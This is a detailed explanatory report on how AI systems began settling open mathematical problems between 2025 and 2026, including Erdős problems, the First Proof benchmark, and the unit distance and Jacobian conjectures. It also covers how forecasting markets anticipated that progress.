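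Some apparent changes in confidence come from how a market is set up. In July 2025 the market with no option after 2050 gave a 64% chance of a solution before 2035. Its traders had to divide 100% among dates up to 2050, even if they thought AI might take longer. Multiplying 64% by the 84% chance of a solution before 2050 gives 54%, close to the 50% that another market gave by February 2026.

Between January and August 2025, while AI was winning olympiad gold, the median Metaculus forecast moved 20 months further into the future. At least four of the 18 forecasters in August had joined since January, and in a group that small, new members can shift the median even if nobody changes their forecast. The shift was also small compared with the spread of the August forecasts, the middle half of which ran from before 2030 to October 2044.

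After August the forecast hardly changed, although AI systems had begun to settle well-known open problems by June 2026. Because the time left before 2030 had shrunk from nearly four and a half years to three and a half, a steady 27% implied a yearly chance about a fifth higher. It is also possible that few of the 17 people had looked at the question again, so we cannot tell from the number alone whether they had become more confident.

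Larger groups have forecast whether AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem. In November 2024, 73 Metaculus users gave a median of 1% on clearthis and Caracoa's *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, which had a deadline of July 2025. No AI system had solved one by then, but a deadline eight months away did not test the users' longer-term views. In November 2025, Metaculus users gave AI a 38% chance on a question about who would solve the next Millennium Prize Problem, rather than when (isinlor, 2020).

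Apart from the 55% outlier, the prices and forecasts from mid-2025 onwards give a rough range of about 25% to 30% for the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030. LEAP's median expert gave 20%, even though LEAP's question allowed an extra year and also counted human solutions with substantial help from AI. The few people who followed the question on these sites were more optimistic than the typical expert, but still thought AI would probably not solve one before 2030.

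## October 2025 to April 2026: the first open problems solved

The first open problems that AI solved were far more obscure than the Millennium Prize Problems. Most came from Thomas Bloom's online catalogue of Erdős problems. The first big announcement about them came in October 2025, when Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that the company's GPT-5 model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". GPT-5 had actually found published papers that already solved them. Bloom called Weil's claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025).

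### What "open" meant in the catalogue

The search began when Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing the catalogue one evening and thought problem 339 looked too straightforward to still be open. In the past he would have searched Google, but this time he asked ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution (Scientific American, *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*). He and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then found published solutions to nine more problems in the same way. Their account in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) correctly presents all ten solutions as previously published, so the mistake was in the announcement, not their work.

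Bloom lists a problem as open when, in his words, "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it" (quoted in Slashdot, *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math*, 2025). Erdős scattered his questions across more than 1,500 papers. At the end of October 2025, Bloom listed 685 of 1,105 problems as open. Experts had failed for decades to solve some of these. Others had received almost no attention, or had been solved by someone who did not know that Erdős had posed them. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) mentions an extreme case, problem 707, to which Marshall Hall had published a counterexample decades before Erdős posed it.

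### The first solutions accepted as new

In December 2025 two friends in their early twenties began giving batches of Erdős problems to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Kevin Barreto was an undergraduate at the University of Cambridge, and Liam Price had studied some mathematics at college but left before finishing. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that the model made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer. They learned to word their prompts so that the problem seemed easier than it was. This wording implied that a proof existed, much as an olympiad problem does.

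On Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof for problem 333, believing it was the first that a language model had solved entirely on its own. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper.

Their next attempt held up. On 4 January 2026 Barreto announced a solution to problem 728, which asks when certain numbers divide others. GPT-5.2 Pro had written an informal argument, and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, had turned it into a Lean proof. But the catalogue's wording was vague and allowed trivial answers, so the site's users worked out what Erdős probably meant. GPT-5.2 Pro then adapted its argument, and Aristotle produced a new formal proof on 6 January. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes this as the first recognised case of an AI solving an Erdős problem autonomously with no earlier solution found.

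Tao wrote that AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously", after some feedback on a first attempt. The number theorist Carl Pomerance then showed that methods from one of his earlier papers also solve it. Tao still credited the AI with the first solution to address the problem explicitly, but said this was partly because the problem was originally worded so poorly.

Problem 728 was solved five and a half months after olympiad gold. In July 2025, Sheryl Hsu of OpenAI had said she would not be surprised to see models deriving new theorems by the next year. On a generous reading of "new theorem", that happened within days of the start of 2026.

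### Google's search through 700 problems

Google DeepMind already had new solutions by then but had not announced them. Between 2 and 9 December 2025, Feng and colleagues had run a research agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems that Bloom then listed as open. Aletheia, which is built on Gemini Deep Think, writes a proof in ordinary language, checks it and revises it. The team did not have enough experts to read 700 answers, so they relied on this built-in checker to filter them.

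| Stage | Who or what did the filtering | Problems left |
|---|---|---|
| Listed as open | – | 700 |
| Answer possibly correct | Aletheia's checker | 212 |
| Worth a specialist's time | Mathematicians, mostly from other fields | 27 |
| Correct answer to the intended question | Specialists, with outside experts | 13 |

The mathematicians gave a definite verdict on 200 of the 212 answers. They found 137 (68.5%) fundamentally flawed, even though the checker had accepted them. Another 50 were valid proofs of something Erdős had not meant to ask, often something trivial. Nobody had given Aletheia the catalogue's conventions, and it often used the wrong one of two legitimate meanings for a technical term. Only 13 answers (6.5%) correctly solved the problem Erdős intended. The team did not grade the 488 answers that the checker had rejected, which may have included correct proofs.

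The slowest step was finding out whether anyone had already solved the problems. At one point the team thought it had nine new solutions. The version it released in January 2026 reported five new solutions and eight existing ones, and a revision on 5 February changed these figures to four new and nine existing. The number of new solutions fell each time because the team found earlier work, not because of errors in the mathematics.

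Of the nine earlier solutions, Aletheia had found five in the literature. It had written its own proofs for the other four, and people later found older ones. Problem 397 turned out to be a variant of a question from China's 2012 IMO team selection test. Feng and colleagues searched Aletheia's reasoning for signs of copying and found none, but Aletheia could still have absorbed a solution during training. They called this risk "subconscious plagiarism", and a Lean proof cannot rule it out.

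Two of the four new results answered only one part of a problem. In problem 654, Erdős considered *n* points in the plane, no four of them on a circle, and asked whether some point must have almost *n* different distances to the others. Aletheia found a counterexample by placing the points on two perpendicular lines in mirror-image pairs. Each point on one line is equally far from both points of any pair on the other, so no point has more than about three quarters of *n* different distances. Aletheia used powers of 2 on one line and powers of 3 on the other so that no four points lie on a circle.

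Feng and colleagues thought that none of the four results would merit a research paper on its own and that some were at the level of student exercises. They concluded that the problems had stayed open because of "obscurity rather than difficulty", and that the right expert could easily have solved any of them, except possibly problem 1051.

### How Aletheia solved problem 1051

Erdős and Ronald Graham posed problem 1051 in 1980. It starts with an increasing sequence of whole numbers *a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃ and so on that grows extremely fast: from some point on, the *n*th number is at least *c*^(2^*n*) for some fixed *c* greater than 1. One example is 4, 16, 256, 65,536, where each number is the square of the one before. The problem concerns the infinite sum

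1/(*a*₁*a*₂) + 1/(*a*₂*a*₃) + 1/(*a*₃*a*₄) + …

and asks whether it must be irrational, meaning that it does not equal any fraction *p*/*q* of whole numbers. Aletheia proved that it must.

The proof starts from the assumption that the sum equals *p*/*q*. Let the tail be the part of the sum from 1/(*a*ₙ*a*ₙ₊₁) onwards, and let *P*ₙ be the product of the first *n* numbers in the sequence. Multiplying *p*/*q* by *q* × *P*ₙ gives a whole number. So does multiplying each fraction before the tail, because *P*ₙ is a multiple of all their denominators. The tail multiplied by *q* × *P*ₙ must then be a whole number too. It is positive, so it is at least 1, and the tail itself is at least 1/(*q* × *P*ₙ).

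In the example, the first three numbers multiply to 2¹⁴ and the tail from the third fraction onwards is about 1/2²⁴, so *q* would have to be at least about 2¹⁰. Two steps later, the product is 2⁶² and the tail is about 1/2⁹⁶, so *q* would have to be at least about 2³⁴. This lower bound keeps growing, so no fixed *q* is large enough.

Less regular sequences are harder because a huge jump followed by slower growth can make *P*ₙ so large that the comparison no longer gives a contradiction. Aletheia showed that if the sum were a fraction, each number could be at most a fixed multiple of the product of all those before it. This rules out huge jumps and forces the *n*th number to grow roughly like *L*^(2^*n*) for some fixed *L* greater than 1. *P*ₙ then grows roughly like *L*^(2 × 2^*n*), while the tail shrinks like 1/*L*^(3 × 2^*n*). Because 3 is larger than 2, the tail eventually becomes too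 small, as in the example.

The method of studying the tail is classical, but Feng and colleagues did not think Aletheia had taken the proof from any earlier human argument. Five mathematicians graded the original answer, and one marked it wrong because Aletheia had justified an important step only by citing "standard comparison theorems". The graders could not settle the disagreement, so the team published the answer from another run. Barreto later formalised that solution in Lean.

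Mathematicians then worked with Aletheia and Gemini Deep Think on a more general theorem, which did become a research paper. *LeanMarathon* (2026), which describes a system for translating papers into Lean, reports that the formal version of that paper contains 8,513 lines and 111 lemmas and theorems.

Aletheia also wrote a paper in arithmetic geometry without human intervention, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

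### Why the counts mislead

In February 2026, Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column since October. In late March, the blog post *AI for mathematics* put the number solved with AI's help at around 50. The later figure is lower because AI's contribution to most of the 100 was a literature search.

The number of open problems is no better as a measure of progress. Bloom listed 685 at the end of October, 700 in early December and 652 the following August. The number rose at first, even though people and AI were solving problems, because Bloom kept adding new ones.

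*From Solvers to Research* (2026) cautions against reading Google's figure of 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs, because the 13 include existing solutions that Aletheia found and some of the 700 problems were never really open. Even the four new results, 0.6% of the 700, are only a rough guide to Aletheia's ability, since Google's team left most of its answers ungraded.

A narrower count is more useful for judging forecasts. In early February 2026 Feng and colleagues listed ten problems for which an AI had autonomously found a new solution to at least one part. All ten solutions dated from roughly the previous two months. That is about five a month, close to the earlier rate at which everyone combined had solved problems in the catalogue. A forecaster who had expected AI to account for one in a hundred solutions would have been far too cautious. But the AI systems were working through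 a finite backlog of neglected problems that nobody had attempted on this scale.

The AI solutions also tended to stay close to known methods. Barreto, who was partly responsible for four of the ten, stressed that the arguments in all four closely followed earlier human ones. In January Tao said that the more of the work an AI did, the less difficult or novel the solution tended to be. Solutions by AI alone were short and mostly used a standard technique. For moderately complicated solutions, people worked with AI tools, which proved key steps. In the hardest papers, people did most of the mathematics and used AI for tasks such as code and references.

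Problem 1196 did not fit this pattern. It concerns "primitive sets", collections of whole numbers such as 2, 5, 9 and 21 in which no number divides another. Mathematicians had worked on it for 60 years before Price got a solution from ChatGPT in spring 2026, so obscurity cannot explain why it had stayed open. Those mathematicians had started from Erdős's framing of the problem in terms of probability. The model took a different route that led to a proof in less than a page, according to Physics World. Tao said in Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* that people had "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one", and that the problem was perhaps easier than anyone expected.

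Bloom was surprised that hobbyists and undergraduates using publicly available models had produced most of the new results, despite the large companies' attention to his site. He has also criticised the use of his catalogue as a benchmark. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) explains that the problems vary hugely in difficulty, importance and the effort people have put into them. Many that AI solved had been forgotten until his website revived them.

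### First Proof

On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten questions under the name First Proof. Only they had ever answered the questions, and they had kept the answers to themselves, so there could be no forgotten solution in print. They posted their answers in encrypted form and allowed about a week for anyone who wanted to try.

Each of the ten questions in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) had come up in a contributor's own research and had a proof of about five pages or less. Most were lemmas, smaller results on the way to a main theorem. They came from fields as far apart as symplectic geometry and numerical linear algebra. Daniel Spielman of Yale University, for example, asked whether every network contains a fairly large group of points that are only weakly connected to one another, with "weakly" defined precisely using matrices. None of the questions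 was an open problem, because the contributors had already solved all ten, but OpenAI noted that at least a couple had been open for years before the contributors solved them.

The organisers set no marking scheme for the first round, which was much less strict than the second. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) confirms that they neither enforced rules nor marked submissions. They published their own proofs, with comments on the best answers they had obtained from Gemini 3 Deep Think and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, and left other experts to examine the rest informally.

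In the organisers' own tests, the models solved only questions 9 and 10. Their failures took several forms:

- On question 3, Lauren Williams of Harvard University had asked for a random process that settles into a given distribution, but had ruled out defining it in terms of that distribution. The models used a textbook recipe that does exactly this.
- On question 2, some attempts proved a much easier statement that mathematicians already knew.
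- On question 5, several attempts cited lemmas that do not exist, and one made up an entire paper.
- On question 6, Spielman's network problem, ChatGPT admitted that it could not find an answer.

The model's answer to question 10 was better than the official one. Tammy Kolda, who had set the question, found that the model's method needed less computation than hers and relied on an idea she had missed. She then searched for the idea and found it in an existing paper, which the model had not cited.

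The companies did better with systems unavailable to the public. OpenAI first thought that six of its ten proofs were probably correct, then withdrew one after experts found a fault. Google's Aletheia seemed to have solved six, although experts disagreed about one of them. Each company had solved problems the other had not, and together they had at least partly solved about eight, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. Outside groups had several public models check one another's work, but this added only one problem to the organisers' two.

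How much the companies' staff contributed is less certain. Google said there had been no human intervention. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes a "fast sprint" with a model still in training. The model solved two problems at first and at least three more as training went on. Staff sometimes suggested that it retry approaches that had looked promising, asked it to expand proofs after expert feedback, and chose the best of several attempts for some problems. OpenAI's five proofs are therefore hard to classify as fully autonomous.

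The correct proofs were a small part of what people submitted. Daniel Litt, the Toronto mathematician who had been cautious about the olympiad medals, said the models had also "produced thousands and thousands of pages of garbage." Williams estimated that a model will offer a confident solution 90% of the time, whether or not the solution is correct. The mistakes were hard to spot because a model might make one inside a long calculation or cite a real theorem as if it were stronger than it is. A mathematician without access to the companies' systems could easily spend more effort finding a correct proof among the wrong ones than the proof was worth.

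After the deadline, Litt told Scientific American (*AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*) that he had expected two or three clearly correct solutions from publicly available models. Those models did produce two or three, but he later said that overall performance was higher than he had expected. Before the 2025 olympiad, outsiders had also judged the public models accurately and been surprised by unreleased ones. In February Litt still considered every individual AI result in mathematics "vastly overhyped" in some corners of the internet, but he revised that view later in the year.

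### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems is a collection of unsolved problems that doesn't need expert markers, because for each problem a mathematician has helped to write a program, called a verifier, that can check a proposed solution. One problem asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid of 668 rows and 668 columns filled with 1 and −1 where any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Finding one is very hard because there are far too many possible grids to try, but a computer can check a proposed grid almost instantly by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

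This design does not work for most open problems, because they ask for a proof of a general statement and leave no object for a program to check. If a problem asks for an object that does not exist, the verifier cannot show this, so the problem has no acceptable answer. Adamczewski and Bloom report Epoch AI's estimate that 10–40% of the problems are unsolvable for this reason. In July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems because it no longer trusted their verifiers to recognise a correct solution reliably.

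By late March 2026 researchers had obtained solutions to a Ramsey-style problem about hypergraphs from three models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Hypergraphs are networks whose links can join more than two points, and Ramsey theory studies how large a structure can become before a particular pattern must appear in it. On 31 July Epoch AI removed this problem as well, because it decided the problem had never been notable enough for the collection.

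Epoch AI had already withdrawn another problem with an AI-generated solution in early March, on the grounds that no solution to it would be publishable in its own right. Both withdrawals may have been correct, since it is hard to judge a problem's importance before seeing how it is solved. But if curators reconsider a problem's importance mainly after an AI has solved it, they will undercount AI successes.

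The count also depends on how they assign credit. Epoch AI marked the Hadamard matrix of order 668 as solved by AI on 12 August, after an Anthropic researcher credited a team of three people and Claude, but said it would revise this if the people had supplied significant core ideas. The day before, it had marked an algebra problem as solved by humans because the mathematicians could not separate their reasoning from the AI's. In September it introduced a "human + AI" label for such cases and applied it to several problems. At that point, the Hadamard matrix was the only one of about 50 problems in the collection listed in Epoch AI's change log as solved by AI alone, and that status was still provisional.

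In Metaculus' *How many problems solved by AI will the official FrontierMath Open Problems*, 118 forecasters predicted how many solutions Epoch AI's index would credit to AI on 1 May 2026. They gave a 62.6% chance to one or fewer, which is what happened, 29.3% to exactly two, and 8.1% to more than two. Unlike most forecasts of AI mathematics, this one did not underestimate progress. As a 37.4% forecast of at least two solutions, it has a Brier score of 0.14, better than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. However, the index could have shown two if Epoch AI had kept the problem it withdrew in March and credited the solution to AI.

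## May to August 2026: well-known conjectures settled and a bet conceded

On 20 May 2026, less than three weeks after the deadline for that forecast, OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, one of Erdős's favourite problems. In April, Quanta Magazine had written that no single AI result in mathematics was yet a "world-beating breakthrough".

### What Erdős conjectured

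The conjecture concerns how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Evenly spaced points on a line give *n* − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. In 1946 Erdős noticed that the same grid gives more pairs if one of its longer distances is used as the unit. Two grid points *a* steps apart horizontally and *b* steps vertically are √(*a*² + *b*²) apart, and some whole numbers are a sum of two squares in several ways, such as 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7². Allowing for direction and order, every point well inside the grid has 16 others at distance √65. Shrinking the grid until √65 becomes 1 therefore gives about 8*n* pairs.

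Larger numbers can have more such representations, and the best choice of number gives *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) pairs for some constant *C*. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that for any fixed ε above zero, any large enough set of *n* points has fewer than *n*^(1 + ε) pairs one unit apart. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is of order *n*^(4/3). Erdős offered $300 for a proof or disproof in 1982 and later raised the prize to $500.

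OpenAI's model proved that, for infinitely many values of *n*, *n* points can be arranged so that at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs are a unit distance apart, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin of Princeton University then showed that δ can be 0.014. This adds a factor of only about 1.2 for a million points, but any fixed positive δ refutes the conjecture. The true exponent is still unknown, and *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) notes the gap between Sawin's 1.014 and the upper limit of 4/3.

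### The construction

Erdős's grid consists of the Gaussian integers, numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. There are many similar systems, each belonging to a "number field", which extends the ordinary fractions by adding roots of polynomials. An obvious generalisation, taking more and more points from a different field, does not improve on Erdős's bound. Sawin explains in Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, a companion paper by nine mathematicians, that every fixed field of the suitable kind gives the same bound, so the choice of field appears not to matter.

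The model used a sequence of fields of increasing degree. The points of each field form a lattice, a higher-dimensional grid, in a space with *f* complex coordinates, where *f* grows with the degree. Erdős's grid is the case *f* = 1. Erdős enlarged the region from which he took points, while the new construction keeps the region's size fixed in each coordinate and increases *f*.

Such a region contains at most *A*^*f* lattice points, for some constant *A*. Some elements of the lattice have length 1 in every coordinate, so adding one of them to a point moves it by one unit in each coordinate. If there are enough such elements, they join at least about (*AB*)^*f* pairs of points, where *B* is a constant greater than 1. Keeping only one of the *f* coordinates puts the points in the ordinary plane without merging any of them, and joined pairs stay one unit apart. Since *n* is at most *A*^*f*,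 there are at least about *n*^(1 + log *B*/log *A*) pairs. *A* and *B* do not change as *f* grows, so the exponent stays above 1.

The hard part is finding fields of ever higher degree that supply enough steps without spreading their points too thinly. Number theorists already knew of suitable fields, in structures called infinite class field towers, and had used them in coding theory and sphere packing, but few people working on distances in the plane knew about them.

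### Who checked the proof, and why people had missed it

OpenAI asked outside mathematicians to check the argument before announcing it. Among them was the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt, who knew the theory of class field towers and soon convinced himself that the proof was correct. Litt and his eight coauthors on the companion paper reduced it to a few pages. *Beyond the Library* (2026), which describes a system for translating research papers into Lean, reports a 14,831-line formal version that assumes two older theorems about these towers.

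OpenAI describes the system as a general-purpose reasoning model that it was testing on a collection of Erdős problems. According to Alon and colleagues, the model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the writing. The disproof is therefore an autonomous result, and it came ten months after olympiad gold. Unlike most of the Erdős problems solved the previous winter, this one had not been neglected. Noga Alon of Princeton thought it fair to say that everyone in combinatorial geometry had worked on it.

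Most of them had tried to prove it. Thomas Bloom, who runs the catalogue of Erdős problems, said success required someone who would spend a long time on the problem, doubt Erdős's belief, persist with other number fields and know class field theory. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He had considered letting the degree increase, but called that "a very scary dynamic" that often does not work out. Melanie Matchett Wood believed the nine would have found a counterexample if someone had brought them together a month earlier and asked for one, though nobody had a reason to.

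Timothy Gowers first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be finished, and was relieved the next day to learn that it was a disproof. He could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, but he thought a proof would need a major new idea. He proposed measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. He guessed that a few hints would help an expert greatly with the disproof: look for a counterexample, generalise the Gaussian integers, and let the degree of the fields increase. Even so, he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals in the field, "without any hesitation".

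In the companion paper, Gowers bet that progress was not about to level off and that AI would soon solve many problems that people could not dismiss as easier than expected. Litt wrote that AI had so far had minimal impact on his own fields, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, but that he did not expect this to last long. Neither gave a date or a probability. On 16 April, Bloom had put the unit distance problem on a list of the top ten Erdős problems, partly to show that not all Erdős problems were trivial. He admitted that he had expected AI to make progress on a couple of the ten eventually, but not within about a month.

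### First Proof's second round

In June, the second round of First Proof tested what mathematicians could do with the systems available to them, which the success of OpenAI's unreleased model had not shown. The organisers turned down offers to test companies' internal models, according to Harvard FAS. They ran every system themselves so that no one could help it, and allowed 24 hours for all ten questions.

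In the first round the organisers had left marking to informal discussion. This time 30 specialists, three for each question, met at Harvard University on 4 and 5 June. They received the answers under animal names such as Ocelot and Badger, so they did not know which system had written each one. Two or three specialists reviewed each answer as they would a journal submission, and the organisers combined their reports into a single verdict.

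Three of the four systems were "harnesses", programs that call a public model many times and have it check and revise its work. The fourth was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt per question. The verdicts and costs come from *First Proof Second Batch*.

| System | Main model | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich, Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
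| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil passed six questions, counting the first two grades as passes, and produced nothing for a seventh because of server errors at OpenAI. ChatGPT passed that question, and the organisers thought ProofCouncil plausibly would have too, so Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives the best score as six or seven out of ten. Technical faults also corrupted part of Momus's run, so its score is a poor measure of the underlying model's ability.

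ChatGPT's five passes for $117 may be the most informative result. The UCLA harness used the same model and also earned five passes, but cost 41 times as much. ProofCouncil earned one more pass, or probably two, at 27 times ChatGPT's cost. Most of the ability shown in June was therefore already in a model that any subscriber could question directly.

The time a question had taken people was a poor predictor of how well the systems would do on it. Question 6, about lattices built from tree-shaped networks, took its two contributors four to five months of serious work, and ChatGPT answered it essentially flawlessly for $11. Question 4, on stretching four-dimensional boxes, took Larry Guth of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about two weeks at a third of his working time, and no system made substantial progress on it. ChatGPT's answer cited a theorem nearly identical to the question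 and attributed it to one of Guth's papers, which contains no such theorem.

Referees complained repeatedly about this kind of gap. The systems tended to prove routine steps in great detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones. They also handled other people's work poorly. Richard Schwartz of Brown University had adapted question 2 from his published theorem about paper Möbius bands, and wrote in advance that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution unlike his own. Three systems passed, but all three had followed his proof, in places even using his labels, and two never cited it.

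But some answers were original. ProofCouncil's solution to question 5, about a randomly fluctuating heat equation, used a different method from the contributors' and proved a stronger intermediate result. The contributors' own solution had taken them four to five weeks.

Before the test, Sam Payne and Jidong Wang of the University of Michigan, who contributed question 8, estimated that a sufficiently advanced AI had a 40–50% chance of clearly and correctly verifying the final, hardest step. All four systems failed, although the referees thought an expert could perhaps repair one of the answers.

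Nature reported that the systems had not matched top mathematicians. The questions were somewhat harder for AI than a random sample of lemmas would have been, because the organisers had tested the candidate questions on several public models in April and dropped two that had close answers in the literature. None of those models had solved any of the remaining ten.

### The Jacobian conjecture

Litt's expectation about algebraic geometry came true within two months. Ott-Heinrich Keller posed the Jacobian conjecture in 1939. It concerns polynomial maps, which use polynomial formulas to turn one list of numbers into another. For example, one such map turns (*x*, *y*) into (*x* + *y*², *y*). This map is easy to reverse by subtracting the square of the second number from the first.

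The Jacobian determinant of a map is calculated from its derivatives and measures how much the map stretches space near each point. If it is not zero at a point, no two points close to it have the same output, so the map is reversible near that point. Keller asked whether a polynomial map, whose variables may be complex numbers, must be reversible everywhere by another polynomial map if its determinant is a non-zero constant.

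On 19 July 2026, during the football World Cup final, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted "hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx", as Monash Lens' article of that name recounts. He had found a counterexample using the company's Claude Fable 5 model. It takes (*x*, *y*, *z*) to three new numbers:

- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
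- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. A patient student could check this by hand. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Fortune that someone had verified the result in Lean before he woke up the next morning (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*). *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed it in Isabelle, another proof checker.

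Two days later, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on his blog What's new, Terence Tao offered an explanation for why a counterexample so easy to check had stayed hidden for 87 years. The map has degree seven, so its determinant could be a polynomial of degree up to 18, with about 1,300 coefficients besides the constant, all of which must be zero. The map's three polynomials in three variables have 120 adjustable coefficients each, and the total of 360 is far too few to expect that many cancellations by chance. Tao concluded that a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find the map.

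He then explained where the cancellations come from. The cubic polynomial (*t* − 1)(*t* − 2)(*t* − 3) can be written as a linear polynomial times a quadratic one in three ways, since any of its three factors can be the linear polynomial. Multiplication therefore sends three different inputs to the same output. But if the root of the linear polynomial differs from both roots of the quadratic, a small change to the inputs cannot swap them, so nearby inputs give different products once the overall scale of the two factors is fixed. The multiplication is thus reversible near every such input but not as a whole, as a counterexample requires.

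The inputs still have to form ordinary three-dimensional space, and in general they do not. Tao showed that a particular slice of the inputs does, after a polynomial change of coordinates, and that the map on this slice is essentially Alpöge's. He called this last coincidence a "miracle" and said he had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

Mathematicians extended the result almost at once. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) points out that adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, credits Gallagher with an infinite family of examples on 20 July and Speyer with a geometric explanation on 23 July. The two-dimensional case remained open.

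Alpöge's announcement credited Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago with prompting the question and Fable with work leading to the map. That wording leaves some doubt about how far Alpöge guided the model, so the result is harder to classify as autonomous than the unit distance disproof. Mathew told Fortune that one could check the answer but that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story." Tao and others supplied much of the missing explanation within days.

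Both conjectures were false, and both counterexamples look natural in hindsight. In May Litt had asked how many well-known problems have a short, clever solution that specialists have overlooked, and he suspected that people were about to find quite a few. If so, how long a problem has been open is weaker evidence of its difficulty for AI than historical base rates imply, because some of that time reflects a shared wrong belief or a lack of people who know both relevant fields.

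Manifold's prediction market *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* covered results of this kind. It used Wikipedia's August 2025 list of open conjectures, which includes the Riemann hypothesis. In October 2025 its 16 traders gave AI an 18% chance of proving a listed conjecture before 2027 and a 47% chance before 2030. If the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis meets the market's conditions, the 18% forecast has a Brier score of 0.67. With so few traders, however, the market is weak evidence of what informed people believed.

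Buzzard also thought AI had some way to go. In July, four months before the Riemann hypothesis proof, he told Fortune that AI could not yet write a delicate 150-page proof, because language models tend to cover gaps with plausible filler.

### OpenAI's ten results

Until August, each famous success had been a single counterexample. On 1 August OpenAI released ten results that an internal version of its next major model, Astra, had found. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes them as a selection of results on problems with no progress on the main question for at least a decade.

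Some results were again constructions or disproofs. Astra constructed a "non-sofic" group, an algebraic structure that simpler finite ones cannot approximate in a certain sense, and disproved a conjecture by Alain Connes about when two groups must be the same. Others were proofs of general statements, which Gowers had found harder to imagine a machine producing. Astra determined, in every dimension, the largest volume of a convex shape whose centre of mass is the only point inside it with whole-number coordinates. It also proved that if two players cannot always win a certain kind of quantum game, their chance of winning many copies at once falls exponentially with the number of copies.

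The quantum result shows how fast the models were changing. Henry Yuen had spent a couple of years on the question as a graduate student and in 2016 proved a weaker version, with a slower rate of decline. About a month before the announcement, he tried GPT-5.5 on the exponential version, and it made little progress. Yuen wrote that Astra's proof began where his paper had stopped and overcame the limits of his method.

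People prepared the manuscripts with Astra's help, and Astra then translated each argument into Lean. According to Quartz (2026), the manuscript was 249 pages long and the Lean files contained no unproved steps.

### Costs, failures and missing credit

OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find the solutions, the units of text for which users pay, would cost roughly $2,000 in total at the price of its GPT-5.6 Sol model. OpenAI's wording refers to the whole set, or about $200 per problem, though Willison (2026) understood it as $2,000 per problem. Either amount is far less than a mathematician's salary, but the estimate excludes the cost of developing Astra and of any failed attempts.

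Noam Brown of OpenAI wrote that the company had tried other major problems without success, including Millennium Prize Problems, and that it had not spent much on each (quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). Willison pointed out that OpenAI did not say how many problems it had tried and failed to solve. Ten successes in 20 attempts would suggest a much better chance of solving the next problem than ten in 1,000.

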